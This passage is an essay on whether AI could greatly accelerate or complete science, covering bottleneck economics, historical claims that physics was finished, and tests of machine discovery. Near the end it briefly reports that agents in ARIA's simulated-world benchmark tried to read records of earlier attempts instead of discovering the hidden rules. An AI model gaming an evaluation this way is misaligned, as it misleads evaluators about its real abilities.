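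growth rate = ζ · Z^(φ−1) · D / [γ · (μ/M)^b + (1 − γ) · (w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Z is the current level of the outcome, D is the budget, ζ (zeta) is a constant, and φ plays the same role as in the idea production function. A unit of work costs μ/M if a machine does it (the machine's price divided by its productivity) and w/H if a person does it (the wage divided by the person's productivity). The denominator is therefore a kind of average cost of research tasks.

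If the machines become infinitely productive at their tasks, their cost, μ/M, falls to zero. The first term in the brackets disappears, and the average cost becomes (1 − γ)^(1/b) · w/H. All-human research would have an average cost of w/H, so the largest possible speed-up over it is 1/(1 − γ)^(1/b). With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the limit is 1/(1 − γ)². In the strictest case, where the group needs every task in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, b is 1 and the limit is 1/(1 − γ).

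| Share of tasks machines do | Limit if σ = 0.5 (θ = −1) | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit in the strictest case (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2.7-fold | 2-fold |
| 75% | 16-fold | 7.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 27-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 720-fold | 100-fold |

The 4-fold figure consists of two doublings. The first occurs if a laboratory that spends half its budget on analysis and half on experiments gets unlimited free analysis. With θ = −1, output is the harmonic average of the two tasks, and the harmonic average of one and infinity is two, as Jones (2026) points out in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the San Francisco Fed. The second doubling comes from spending the former analysis budget on experiments, which doubles their number. In the strictest case, extra analysis is useless by itself, so only the second doubling remains. If money can't speed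 up the experiments, for example because patients have to take a drug for a year, the second doubling disappears too.

The last tasks matter most because people and money concentrate on whatever machines can't do. With θ = −1, the limit quadruples each time the share of human tasks halves. Automating the first 50% of tasks raises it from 1 to 4, and going from 90% to 95% raises it from 100 to 400. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. Charles Jones, the growth economist who co-wrote the chip study, gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

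High test scores can hide this problem. An AI system that answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets an excellent mark because exams add up the right answers. But if a project has 100 steps that must all work and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, the project succeeds only about 13% of the time, unless someone catches the mistakes.

Benjamin Jones also calculates speed-ups from today's starting point, where about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With θ = −1, making all of those things infinitely productive speeds up progress 2.25-fold. If AI can do only half of their work, because the rest is done by telescopes, buildings and so on, the speed-up falls to 1.44-fold. Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over human tasks. Infinitely productive machines that did 90% of what researchers now do could speed up progress 225-fold.

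The 225-fold figure assumes that equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges also becomes infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending stays as productive as it is now, the same formula gives about 18-fold. Even automating every human task would then give at most 36-fold, because the equipment would limit the pace.

Mediocre machines don't help much either, however many tasks they do. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks for a third of the spending. If they took over the rest with the same cost advantage, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. With θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans now do, even if the machines are infinitely productive. If they take over 80%, they need to become only about ten times as productive. So Amodei's millions of fast AI geniuses would not deliver a tenfold speed-up in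 a field where most human tasks can't be done on a computer. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps modest ones in drug development.

Modest gains would still be worth having. If AI raised productivity growth 1.44-fold, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

### How strong are the bottlenecks in research?

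Jones takes θ = −1 from an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate was negative in every one and about −1 in the median field. This is the best direct evidence available, but the study compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines. A weak colleague and a slow machine may hold back research in different ways.

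The history of research tools provides a rougher test. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced thousands of times faster. Microscopes and telescopes vastly extended human eyesight, yet many diseases and most of the universe's matter remain poorly understood. If tasks could easily replace each other, such tools should have sped up discovery enormously. They did not, which is good evidence that σ is below 1 in research. It is much weaker evidence on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7, because each tool did only a small share of the tasks, and the speed-up would have been modest in either case.

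### Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, including research. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

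They conclude that most past growth came from moving work to these fast-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines they already used had kept improving, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, because weak links among the other tasks would have limited output.

To see how strong this effect is, they suppose that machines become infinitely productive at a fixed group of tasks. If buyers currently spend a share s of the economy's income on those tasks, output is multiplied by

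(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set s at one-third, their rough figure for all cognitive work, and σ at 0.3. Output then rises by only about 18%, because the other two-thirds of the economy still produces no more than before. If architects could draw up plans instantly, the same builders would still have to put up the houses, so extra plans would soon be worth very little.

In this calculation, the replaced workers stay idle. If all the resources once used for cognitive work could move to the other tasks and be equally useful there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and total output would rise by about 78% instead of 18%. Many office workers would not be good at construction work, so the true figure is probably between the two.

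The gain also depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti's slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), an earlier version of the work, used σ = 0.5, and the same experiment raised output by 50%. With σ = 0.75, output more than triples, and as σ approaches 1 the gain grows without limit. In a newer calculation by Charles Jones, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces half of all inputs but output rises by only 19%. The formula gives that answer if σ is 0.2.

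### Two futures from one model

The 18% is a one-off gain from a fixed set of tasks. In the full model, the set keeps growing because extra output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti model the creation of new ideas with the idea production function, using the usual US values of λ = 1 and φ = −2.

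They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second, every industry's machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite around 2060, at which point the model breaks down because it includes no limits on land or energy. The simulation also begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate, so it describes an economy that has already sped up. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

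If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year. They suggest that comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten will need people for decades at least.

The slow future is less certain to stay slow than its 2.5% figure suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback from growth to further growth in a number, Φ (capital phi). If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and Φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is 1 or above and the population is growing, growth explodes. The slow calibration has Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after far more than a century. With Φ = 0.9 it would settle at 9%. In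 the January version, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and growth eventually exploded, yet incomes in 2060 were only 19% above trend. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about long-run growth.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, and each invention is a better way to do one of them. In farming, for example, people have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Adding new tasks could lower output, because each would be another possible weak link.

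The assumption suits farming better than research, where a discovery can make a task unnecessary. A biologist who can rely on AlphaFold's prediction doesn't have to grow a crystal. But new tools can also create work for people. Computers vastly improved some key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones, according to a discussion by the economist Bronwyn Hall that Benjamin Jones cites. Assuming a fixed list of tasks could therefore make AI's effect look either too small or too large.

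Estimates of σ rely on historical data. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer work that puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ for tasks must be lower than these figures, because the figures also reflect firms giving machines more tasks as machines get cheaper.

They also point to spending on computers, whose share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% as computing became much cheaper. This is what happens when σ is below 1, since people buy more computing but not enough to offset the fall in price. The evidence is persuasive for computers that each do a limited range of tasks, but a machine that can learn almost any task is more like a new kind of worker than a cheaper computer.

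*Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an attempt to estimate σ from the sudden move to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Barnett considers what would happen if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. With an optimistic σ of 10, output rises 300-fold, but with a pessimistic σ of 0.5 it rises only 1.5- to 3-fold. The optimistic figure seems hard to defend. When a meeting moves to video, the same people do the same task in a different place. This doesn't show that extra remote work could replace physical work such as plumbing.

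The automation rate is the weakest number. Nobody has kept a record of which tasks machines did in 1950, and Jones and Tonetti thought that paying research assistants to compile one would be a major undertaking, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did at different dates. They call this their "heroic measurement". ChatGPT estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

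A language model's answers could depend on how finely it divides the work, even if its knowledge of factory history is good. The average counts every task equally, but the model might list ten steps in painting a car and only one in managing the factory. The instructions for the car industry also required each task to exist both in 1950 and today, which leaves out newer kinds of work.

If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the measured gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. By Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for Φ, long-run growth in the slow case would then be under 1.5% a year instead of 19%. A rate slightly higher than ChatGPT's would push Φ above 1. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show how consistent ChatGPT's estimates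 are but not whether they are right.

### Why economists and AI optimists disagree

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists disagree mainly about weak links. Coey calls the January version of Jones and Tonetti's model a very reasonable account of past automation, but sees nothing in it specific to AI. Because an economist could have written it ten years ago, Coey thinks it gives people who believe AI has changed the rules little reason to be persuaded.

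One of Coey's objections is that, in the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, a company that could automate a bottleneck would make a fortune, so inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. The objection is strong, but high rewards don't guarantee success. Drug companies would profit enormously from a faster way to test drugs, yet trials have recently become slower.

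The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it counts ideas about AI and ideas about tractors in a single stock. Nor does it let AI change how research works. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries, and λ by helping them choose what to work on. Jones and Tonetti's later calibration to the computer industry reflects some of this optimism by making machines improve faster, but it doesn't include these mechanisms.

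Coey would also add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. In the model, the human workforce grows by 1% a year. If companies could build a workforce that multiplied every year, tasks that now seem permanently short of labour might not stay that way. The model also assumes that people and machines never do a task together, but AI that makes a nurse or a laboratory technician better at a bottleneck task helps even if it replaces no one. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than modelling them.

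A critic who heard Charles Jones speak writes on the blog Bayesian Investor that nearly all of their disagreement is about robots. The critic expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

That goes too far, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or equipment holds back everything else. But the critic is right that the type of weak link matters. Robots can build more power stations and more robots, so a shortage of either can shrink quickly, but they can't make a ten-year study of ageing finish sooner. If machines took over all the human work in research, adding more machines could relieve some of the remaining weak links, such as laboratory space, but not others, such as the time a patient takes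 to recover.

### Tasks within a field and fields within science

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is an average across fields, so it could come true even if medicine barely sped up. This is a fair answer to part of the bottleneck objection, because fields can often advance separately, even though the tasks within a project are usually all necessary. A new drug needs both a molecule and a trial, so a slow trial delays the drug. But mathematicians proved the local smoothing conjecture without having to wait for a lung drug.

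The overall speed-up depends greatly on how the speed-ups of different fields are averaged. Suppose that science has ten equally important fields, and one speeds up 100-fold while the other nine stay the same. The ordinary average is a 10.9-fold speed-up, but the harmonic average is only 1.1-fold. The ordinary average is reasonable for counting discoveries. The harmonic average is closer to what matters for lifespans, because a person with a perfect heart can still die of cancer. Benjamin Jones uses the term "double bottleneck" for the way slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy or human health.

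Fast progress in some fields can't make up for slow progress in others if the goal is to largely complete empirical science. Completing the mathematics of fluids, for example, would not answer an open question about ageing. Even if the forecast is right about the average, the slowest important fields determine when science as a whole could be finished.

Fields do help each other, however, which supports another reply, that abundant thinking can make scarce experiments more useful. Amodei's idea of replacing animal experiments with laboratory tests is an example. The speed-up limits in the table omit this effect because they hold the productivity of the remaining tasks fixed. If AI helped a laboratory learn ten times as much from each experiment, the 4-fold limit for a half-automated field would become 40-fold.

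Some fields have more room for such improvement than others, and a laboratory that already chooses its experiments well has less to gain. In the earlier example, a laboratory could test 100 hypotheses a year, and a screening program raised the number of true ones it found from one to seven or eight. A perfect program would raise it to 100, and finding more would then require more tests. Up to that limit, thinking can make up for scarce experiments to a very large extent in this example.

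### Observations that would favour each side

Economic growth would indicate fairly soon which of Jones and Tonetti's two futures is happening. In 2040, growth should still be under 2.5% a year in the slow one and nearly 10% in the fast one. Growth is a less useful guide to the pace of science, because discoveries could pile up while growth stayed slow if companies had not yet put them to use.

How quickly machines take over the remaining tasks would be more informative. At ChatGPT's estimate of 1.7% a year, the share of tasks that people do would take about 40 years to halve. If it halved within ten years, the prediction of a slow future would be very hard to defend. General-purpose robots doing the work of laboratory technicians in the early 2030s would be strong evidence for the optimists' view, especially if they could handle mice and delicate tissue as well as plates of yeast. If such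 robots still didn't exist in 2040, despite far more capable software, the weak-link view would seem much more plausible.

Pay and prices can also help identify the bottleneck, because scarce inputs tend to earn more. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and they earn more. Their job includes much besides reading scans. If technicians' pay and the price of laboratory time rise as thinking gets cheaper, experiments are probably the bottleneck in research. If AI takes a growing share of research budgets even as its price falls, it is either taking over many new tasks or replacing other inputs more easily than economists expect.

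Researchers could also measure the bottlenecks directly. Benjamin Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which splits the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best AI system in 2025 could do 21% of them. With θ = −1, even infinite productivity on that share of tasks would make the work only 1.6 times as fast as it would be if people did all of it. To estimate θ for machines, experimenters could vary how much AI help teams get with each kind of task and measure how much the finished work improves. A similar experiment in a biology laboratory would be slower and more expensive, but more informative about empirical science. Teams could be given unlimited AI analysis but a fixed number of experiments. The optimists would have a strong case if discoveries kept coming faster as the AI improved, but if progress soon levelled off, the number of experiments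 would be the limit.

It is much harder to find out whether some tasks will always need people. In the slow future, incomes follow almost the same path for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people permanently keep 3% of them.

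## Physics: past announcements that the work was nearly done

Someone has to judge whether a field is nearly finished, however fast machines make research. Physicists have wrongly judged their own field to be nearly finished several times, although popular accounts exaggerate what they said and credit one announcement to the wrong man.

### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

Albert Michelson, the head professor of physics at the University of Chicago, gave a speech at the dedication of the university's new physics laboratory in July 1894. In the speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he warned that it is "never safe" to say physics has no more marvels in store. But he thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established", leaving physicists mainly to apply them more rigorously. He also quoted an unnamed "eminent physicist"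 who expected to find future truths in the sixth decimal place. Michelson was an expert on precise measurement, and the speech was partly an argument for good instruments.

Michelson was bolder in his 1903 book *Light Waves and Their Uses*, which people often quote as if it were the 1894 speech. He wrote that the more important laws and facts "have all been discovered" and that the chance of new discoveries supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". His evidence was that apparent exceptions to a law had usually led to new facts without overthrowing it. Astronomers had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by discovering Neptune. Lord Rayleigh had noticed that nitrogen from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds, and traced the difference to a new element, argon.

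Michelson correctly expected careful measurement to lead to discoveries, but he overestimated how much of the old physics would survive them. Mercury's orbit also departs from Newton's predictions, by 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers looked for another hidden planet, as they had with Uranus, but the error was in Newton's law. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, a new theory of gravity.

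An even more important clue came from Michelson's own laboratory. In 1887 he and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and brought them back together. The ether should have changed the relative travel times by about one part in 200 million, but they found no such effect. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and supposed that something was hiding its effects. In 1905 Einstein's special relativity made the ether unnecessary. Michelson's experiment had produced one of the main results against the principles of physics seven years before he called them firmly established.

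A blunter saying, "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", is usually attributed to the British physicist Lord Kelvin. Today in Science History searched for a printed source and found none, and Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson found no direct evidence that Kelvin said it. Kelvin did give a lecture in 1900 about two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. One was the missing effect of the ether, and the other was that the heat capacities of gases didn't match the theory. Solving these problems took relativity and quantum theory. *Kelvin's clouds* (2021) found twelve textbooks that wrongly list black-body radiation, the glow of hot objects, as one of the clouds.

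### The remark attributed to Born

The physicist Stephen Hawking (1994), in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays*, quotes Max Born as telling visitors to Göttingen in the late 1920s that "physics, as we know it, will be over in six months". The evidence that Born said this is thin, because the quotation comes from a lecture that Hawking wrote half a century later, and he gave no source for it.

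The optimism had a reasonable basis. Paul Dirac had just found an equation that described the electron very well. Physicists knew of only one other particle of matter, the proton, and expected a similar equation for it. Then they discovered the neutron in 1932, along with nuclear forces that Dirac's equation didn't cover. They later found that protons and neutrons are made of smaller particles called quarks.

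### Hawking's 1980 lecture

Hawking quoted Born as a warning before making his own forecast. In April 1980 he became Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, and one of his students read out his inaugural lecture, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?" In it, Hawking asked whether physicists might have a complete, unified theory of all the forces by the end of the century. Johnston (2018) sums up his answer as "maybe" in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*.

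Hawking set a high standard for a complete theory. The theory couldn't contain numbers, such as the mass of the electron, that physicists had to measure and put in by hand, and it had to explain how the universe began. But it didn't have to predict human behaviour, because the equations would be far too hard to solve.

Hawking's main evidence was that physicists had recently unified two of the four known forces, electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force. He also had a candidate for the final theory, N = 8 supergravity. Attempts to combine gravity with quantum theory had given infinite answers, and supergravity added extra particles whose contributions might cancel the infinities. The theory allowed only 28 particles of the type that carries most forces, too few to match the ones physicists had observed, so Hawking suggested that many known particles were composites.

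Another difficulty was that each increase in energy had revealed a new layer of matter, from atoms to nuclei to quarks. Hawking expected gravity to end the series at about 10²⁸ electronvolts (eV), where space would no longer be smooth. For comparison, a chemical reaction releases about 1 eV per atom. Experiments in 1980 had reached about 10¹⁰ eV, so his optimism depended on very few surprises in the remaining 18 powers of ten.

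Some of the predictions he discussed came true. In 1983 experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W and Z particles that the partly unified theory required. But theories that also included the strong nuclear force predicted that protons decay, with a lifetime of about 10³¹ years. Three thousand tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, so about 100 should decay each year. Physicists in Japan have monitored a much larger tank since 1996 without confirming a single decay, which means that the lifetime for the kind of decay those theories favoured must be more than 10³⁴ years.

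In 1985, most physicists turned from supergravity to string theory, which treats particles as tiny loops, although no one had disproved supergravity. According to Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, they reckoned that checking whether supergravity's infinities cancelled would take a good graduate student 300 years. Near the end of the century, Hawking conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that physicists would not quite find a complete theory by the century's end.

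By 2002 Hawking had stopped expecting a final theory. String theory and supergravity had turned out to be parts of a larger collection of theories, each of which works only in certain conditions. He also argued that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a complete theory would refer to itself, like the statement in Gödel's proof. The comparison is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the laws of physics from being few and correct.

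Hawking closed the 1980 lecture with another forecast, which has held up better. He thought computers might soon take over theoretical physics altogether, so the work of human theorists might be nearly over even if the subject was not close to complete.

### What the failures prove

Physicists felt that their work was nearly done in 1894, in the late 1920s and in 1980, and each time they had a great deal left to find. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that physics is almost complete. It may come mostly from having answered the questions that are easy to ask within the existing theory.

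But these failures don't show that physics has no end. Physicists could wrongly announce many times that the work was nearly done and still finish it later. Premature announcements are just as likely whether or not physics can be completed, so they aren't evidence either way.

The list of failures is also selective. People repeat Michelson's words because they proved embarrassing, but nobody tells stories about the geographers who correctly said that no continents were left to find. Hawking notes Dirac's remark that his equation was the basis of "most of physics and all of chemistry", which still looks right nearly a century later. Biologists' old estimates of the number of protein folds failed, but chemists have filled every gap in the periodic table up to element 118. Nobody has counted how often such announcements prove right, and counting would be hard because a later discovery could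 always refute one that now looks correct.

Scientists and philosophers have also made the opposite mistake. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never know what stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists began to work it out from starlight.

### The laws behind everyday matter

In each failed announcement, physicists extended their laws to conditions where nobody had tested them. Michelson's physics failed at very high speeds and inside atoms, and the physics of the late 1920s failed inside the nucleus. The old laws still work in the conditions where people had tested them. For a car on a motorway, relativity changes Newton's answers by less than one part in 100 trillion.

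The physicist Sean Carroll avoids this mistake in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) by arguing only that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, including those behind chemistry, biology and technology. These laws are general relativity, which describes gravity, and the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles and every other force.

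Carroll relies on effective field theory, a way of writing laws that work up to a certain energy whatever happens above it. Newton's laws came with no indication of where they would fail, but an effective field theory includes an estimate of its own limits. If it takes an energy Λ (capital lambda) to make some undiscovered particle, the particle typically changes a process of energy E by a fraction of about

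(E/Λ)²

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, collides protons at 13.6 trillion eV. If an unknown particle is too heavy for the LHC to make, Λ is probably at least a trillion eV. In a chemical reaction, where E is about 1 eV, the particle would make a difference of about one part in 10²⁴.

A light particle could also have escaped notice, but not if it pushed on electrons strongly enough to matter in a living cell. In quantum field theory, an interaction that lets a particle push on electrons also lets colliding electrons create it, so accelerators would have produced such a particle in large numbers. A very light particle could carry a long-range force, but experimenters using sensitive balances have found no new force as strong as gravity at distances above about a twentieth of a millimetre. Even gravity is far too weak to affect chemistry, since inside a hydrogen atom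 it is about 10³⁹ times weaker than the electrical attraction.

The claim doesn't cover dark matter, which makes up about five-sixths of the matter in the universe and whose nature is unknown. Nor does it cover gravity inside black holes or at the very beginning of the universe, for which nobody has a tested theory. It also leaves out almost all higher-level science, because knowing how electrons behave doesn't tell a doctor why a patient has dementia. If Carroll is right, physicists have the complete laws for one domain, but that doesn't mean they can explain everything that happens within it.

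Carroll's claim is easier to defend than Michelson's, even if Michelson would have been just as confident, because it covers only energies and forces that experimenters have already explored rather than all of physics. His argument assumes that quantum field theory holds throughout that range. A deeper theory could replace it, as relativity replaced Newton's physics, but the new theory would have to give almost exactly the same answers in everyday conditions.

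A more interesting objection is that new laws might appear only when particles form something very complicated, such as a brain, which collider experiments don't test. This would require electrons in a brain to behave differently from electrons anywhere else. That is hard to rule out completely, but no experiment has found evidence of it.

Philosophers have also asked whether there is a finite set of fundamental laws. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) points out that a theory which looks simple at large distances may need infinitely many terms at the smallest ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write down a final theory, as Hawking did. It is a much smaller problem for Carroll's argument, because the extra terms have almost no effect at everyday scales.

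The everyday laws don't depend on small-scale details, which protects them but also makes the deeper laws hard to find. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) calls this a blessing and a curse. A physicist can describe a game of snooker by following 22 balls instead of some 10²³ particles, and an engineer can build a bridge without knowing about quarks. But if the small-scale details make no difference to the bridge, nobody can learn about them by studying it.

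### Particle physics since the Higgs boson

In 2012 experimenters at the LHC found the Higgs boson, the last particle the Standard Model predicted. They have since found dozens of new combinations of quarks, but no confirmed particle outside the model. In December 2015 two teams reported a faint sign of one, and theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it. By the following August, more data had shown that the sign was a statistical fluke. In 2021 a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed to disagree with theory, but newer calculations have largely removed the disagreement. The 500 papers are an extreme case of the validation bottleneck. Theorists already had far more ideas than experimenters could test, so a machine that produced another 5,000 papers would not have helped.

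A field can look finished when it only lacks the instruments to find what remains. If producing the next new particle takes 100 times the LHC's energy, the LHC will give the same results as if there were no more particles. CERN's proposed successor to the LHC would need a tunnel about 91 kilometres long, and its first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. A ring using the LHC's magnets would have to be about 2,000 light years around to reach Hawking's 10²⁸ eV.

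Unanswered questions are the best sign that particle physics isn't finished. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, why neutrinos have mass, or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. But some of the answers may lie at energies that no machine will ever reach. Progress in particle physics could then stop while important truths remained undiscovered.

Physicists can test some theories about energies that colliders can't reach. The search for proton decay, for example, tests theories about energies tens of billions of times higher than the LHC's. A large tank of water contains so many protons that even a very rare decay could be detected. Such experiments are in the spirit of Michelson's sixth decimal place. But finding nothing rules out only the theories that predicted an effect large enough to see.

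### Horgan's end and Rescher's rising costs

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists will keep filling in and applying what they know, but will never again find anything as revolutionary as evolution, quantum mechanics or the structure of DNA. He thought the remaining questions would attract "ironic science", speculation that nobody can test, and he put string theory in this category.

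Some evidence supports Horgan. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces by 2020, and he won. But two years after his book appeared, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which almost nobody had expected and nobody has fully explained. Horgan can reply that this changed the big bang theory without replacing it, but his thesis becomes very hard to test if every discovery that fits into an existing framework counts as a detail. It also took decades for people to see how much relativity and quantum theory had changed physics, so any comparison of greatness favors older discoveries over recent ones.

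The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Scientists first study the conditions that are easiest to reach, then need ever more powerful technology to reach the next ones. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he argued that equal advances therefore require ever greater resources. A simple version of his rule is

number of major findings = k · log₁₀(total resources spent)

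where k is a constant. Each time total spending grows tenfold, scientists make the same number of major findings as they did during the previous tenfold increase. With a fixed annual budget, spending passes these marks after 10, 100 and 1,000 years. Progress slows down forever but never stops, so Rescher's view doesn't imply that science has an end. It does imply that automation would help less than people hope, since even a 10 million-fold increase in total resources would bring only seven more steps of equal size.

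Rescher's rule fits particle physics well, and the 18-fold rise in research effort on computer chips is at least similar to the pattern it describes. The rule fits biology less well. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later, so biologists could ask many new questions without larger budgets. Much of biology also doesn't involve extreme energies or temperatures. And the rule depends on which findings count as major. If people raise that standard as knowledge grows, they will see a slowdown even if there isn't one.

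### Could a machine have discovered general relativity?

Michelson had a vital clue to relativity and didn't recognize it. To test whether a machine would do better, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed in February 2026 that researchers train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

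If a model trained on texts up to 1911 produced general relativity, that would be strong evidence that a machine can invent a new concept, which is harder than combining old ones. It would be weaker evidence that a machine can choose an important question, because the training data would include Einstein's early work on the theory. By 1911 he had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. He had also predicted that gravity bends starlight, though by only half the correct angle. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's theory.

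The examiners' own knowledge could also make the test too easy. If a model produced 1,000 theories and the examiners picked out general relativity, they would be doing the hardest part themselves. A fair test would require the model to select one theory and output an observation that could prove it wrong.

Attempts so far have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the quantum idea, but the answer went no further. Usually it imitated the language of old physics.

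*Introducing talkie* describes another team's much larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to 张, it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because historical documents can carry the wrong date. A model that has seen even a few misdated pages about general relativity could pass Hassabis's test without discovering anything. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the leading modern models learn from many trillions of tokens, and there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a model of similar ability.

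Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason in *LLMs can't jump* to expect failure however much text a model is trained on. He distinguishes abduction (proposing a new hypothesis to explain something) from induction (finding patterns in many examples) and deduction (working out what follows from given premises). Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its starting assumptions. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given those assumptions, but calls it "structurally incapable" of proposing them. He suggests adding models that simulate the physical world.

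One experiment supports part of this. In 2025 the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different, incorrect law for each system instead of finding the single law that governed them all. But this was a specialized model of orbits, so it isn't strong evidence about what the best general systems can do. "Structurally incapable" also looks too strong after this year's mathematics. Mullainathan described an AI disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős as a real conceptual advance, although it drew on ideas already in the literature, and OpenAI's proof of local smoothing depended on a new equation. No machine has yet made such a leap about nature and had experiments confirm it.

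Simulated worlds can avoid the problem of misdated documents. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, puts AI agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules and scores how well they discover them. Information also leaked in early runs, when some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules afresh. ARIA can hide those records, but unlike scientists studying nature, its agents can be sure there is a complete set of rules to find, because someone wrote them.

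## Bostrom and Wolfram: whether discovery has an end point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects technology to reach a limit and thinks the most important discoveries may run out as well. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software company founder, argues that nobody will ever finish science, with or without AI.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include language and double-entry bookkeeping.

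He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. Similarly, people should eventually obtain even a capability they neglect, because general progress will make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

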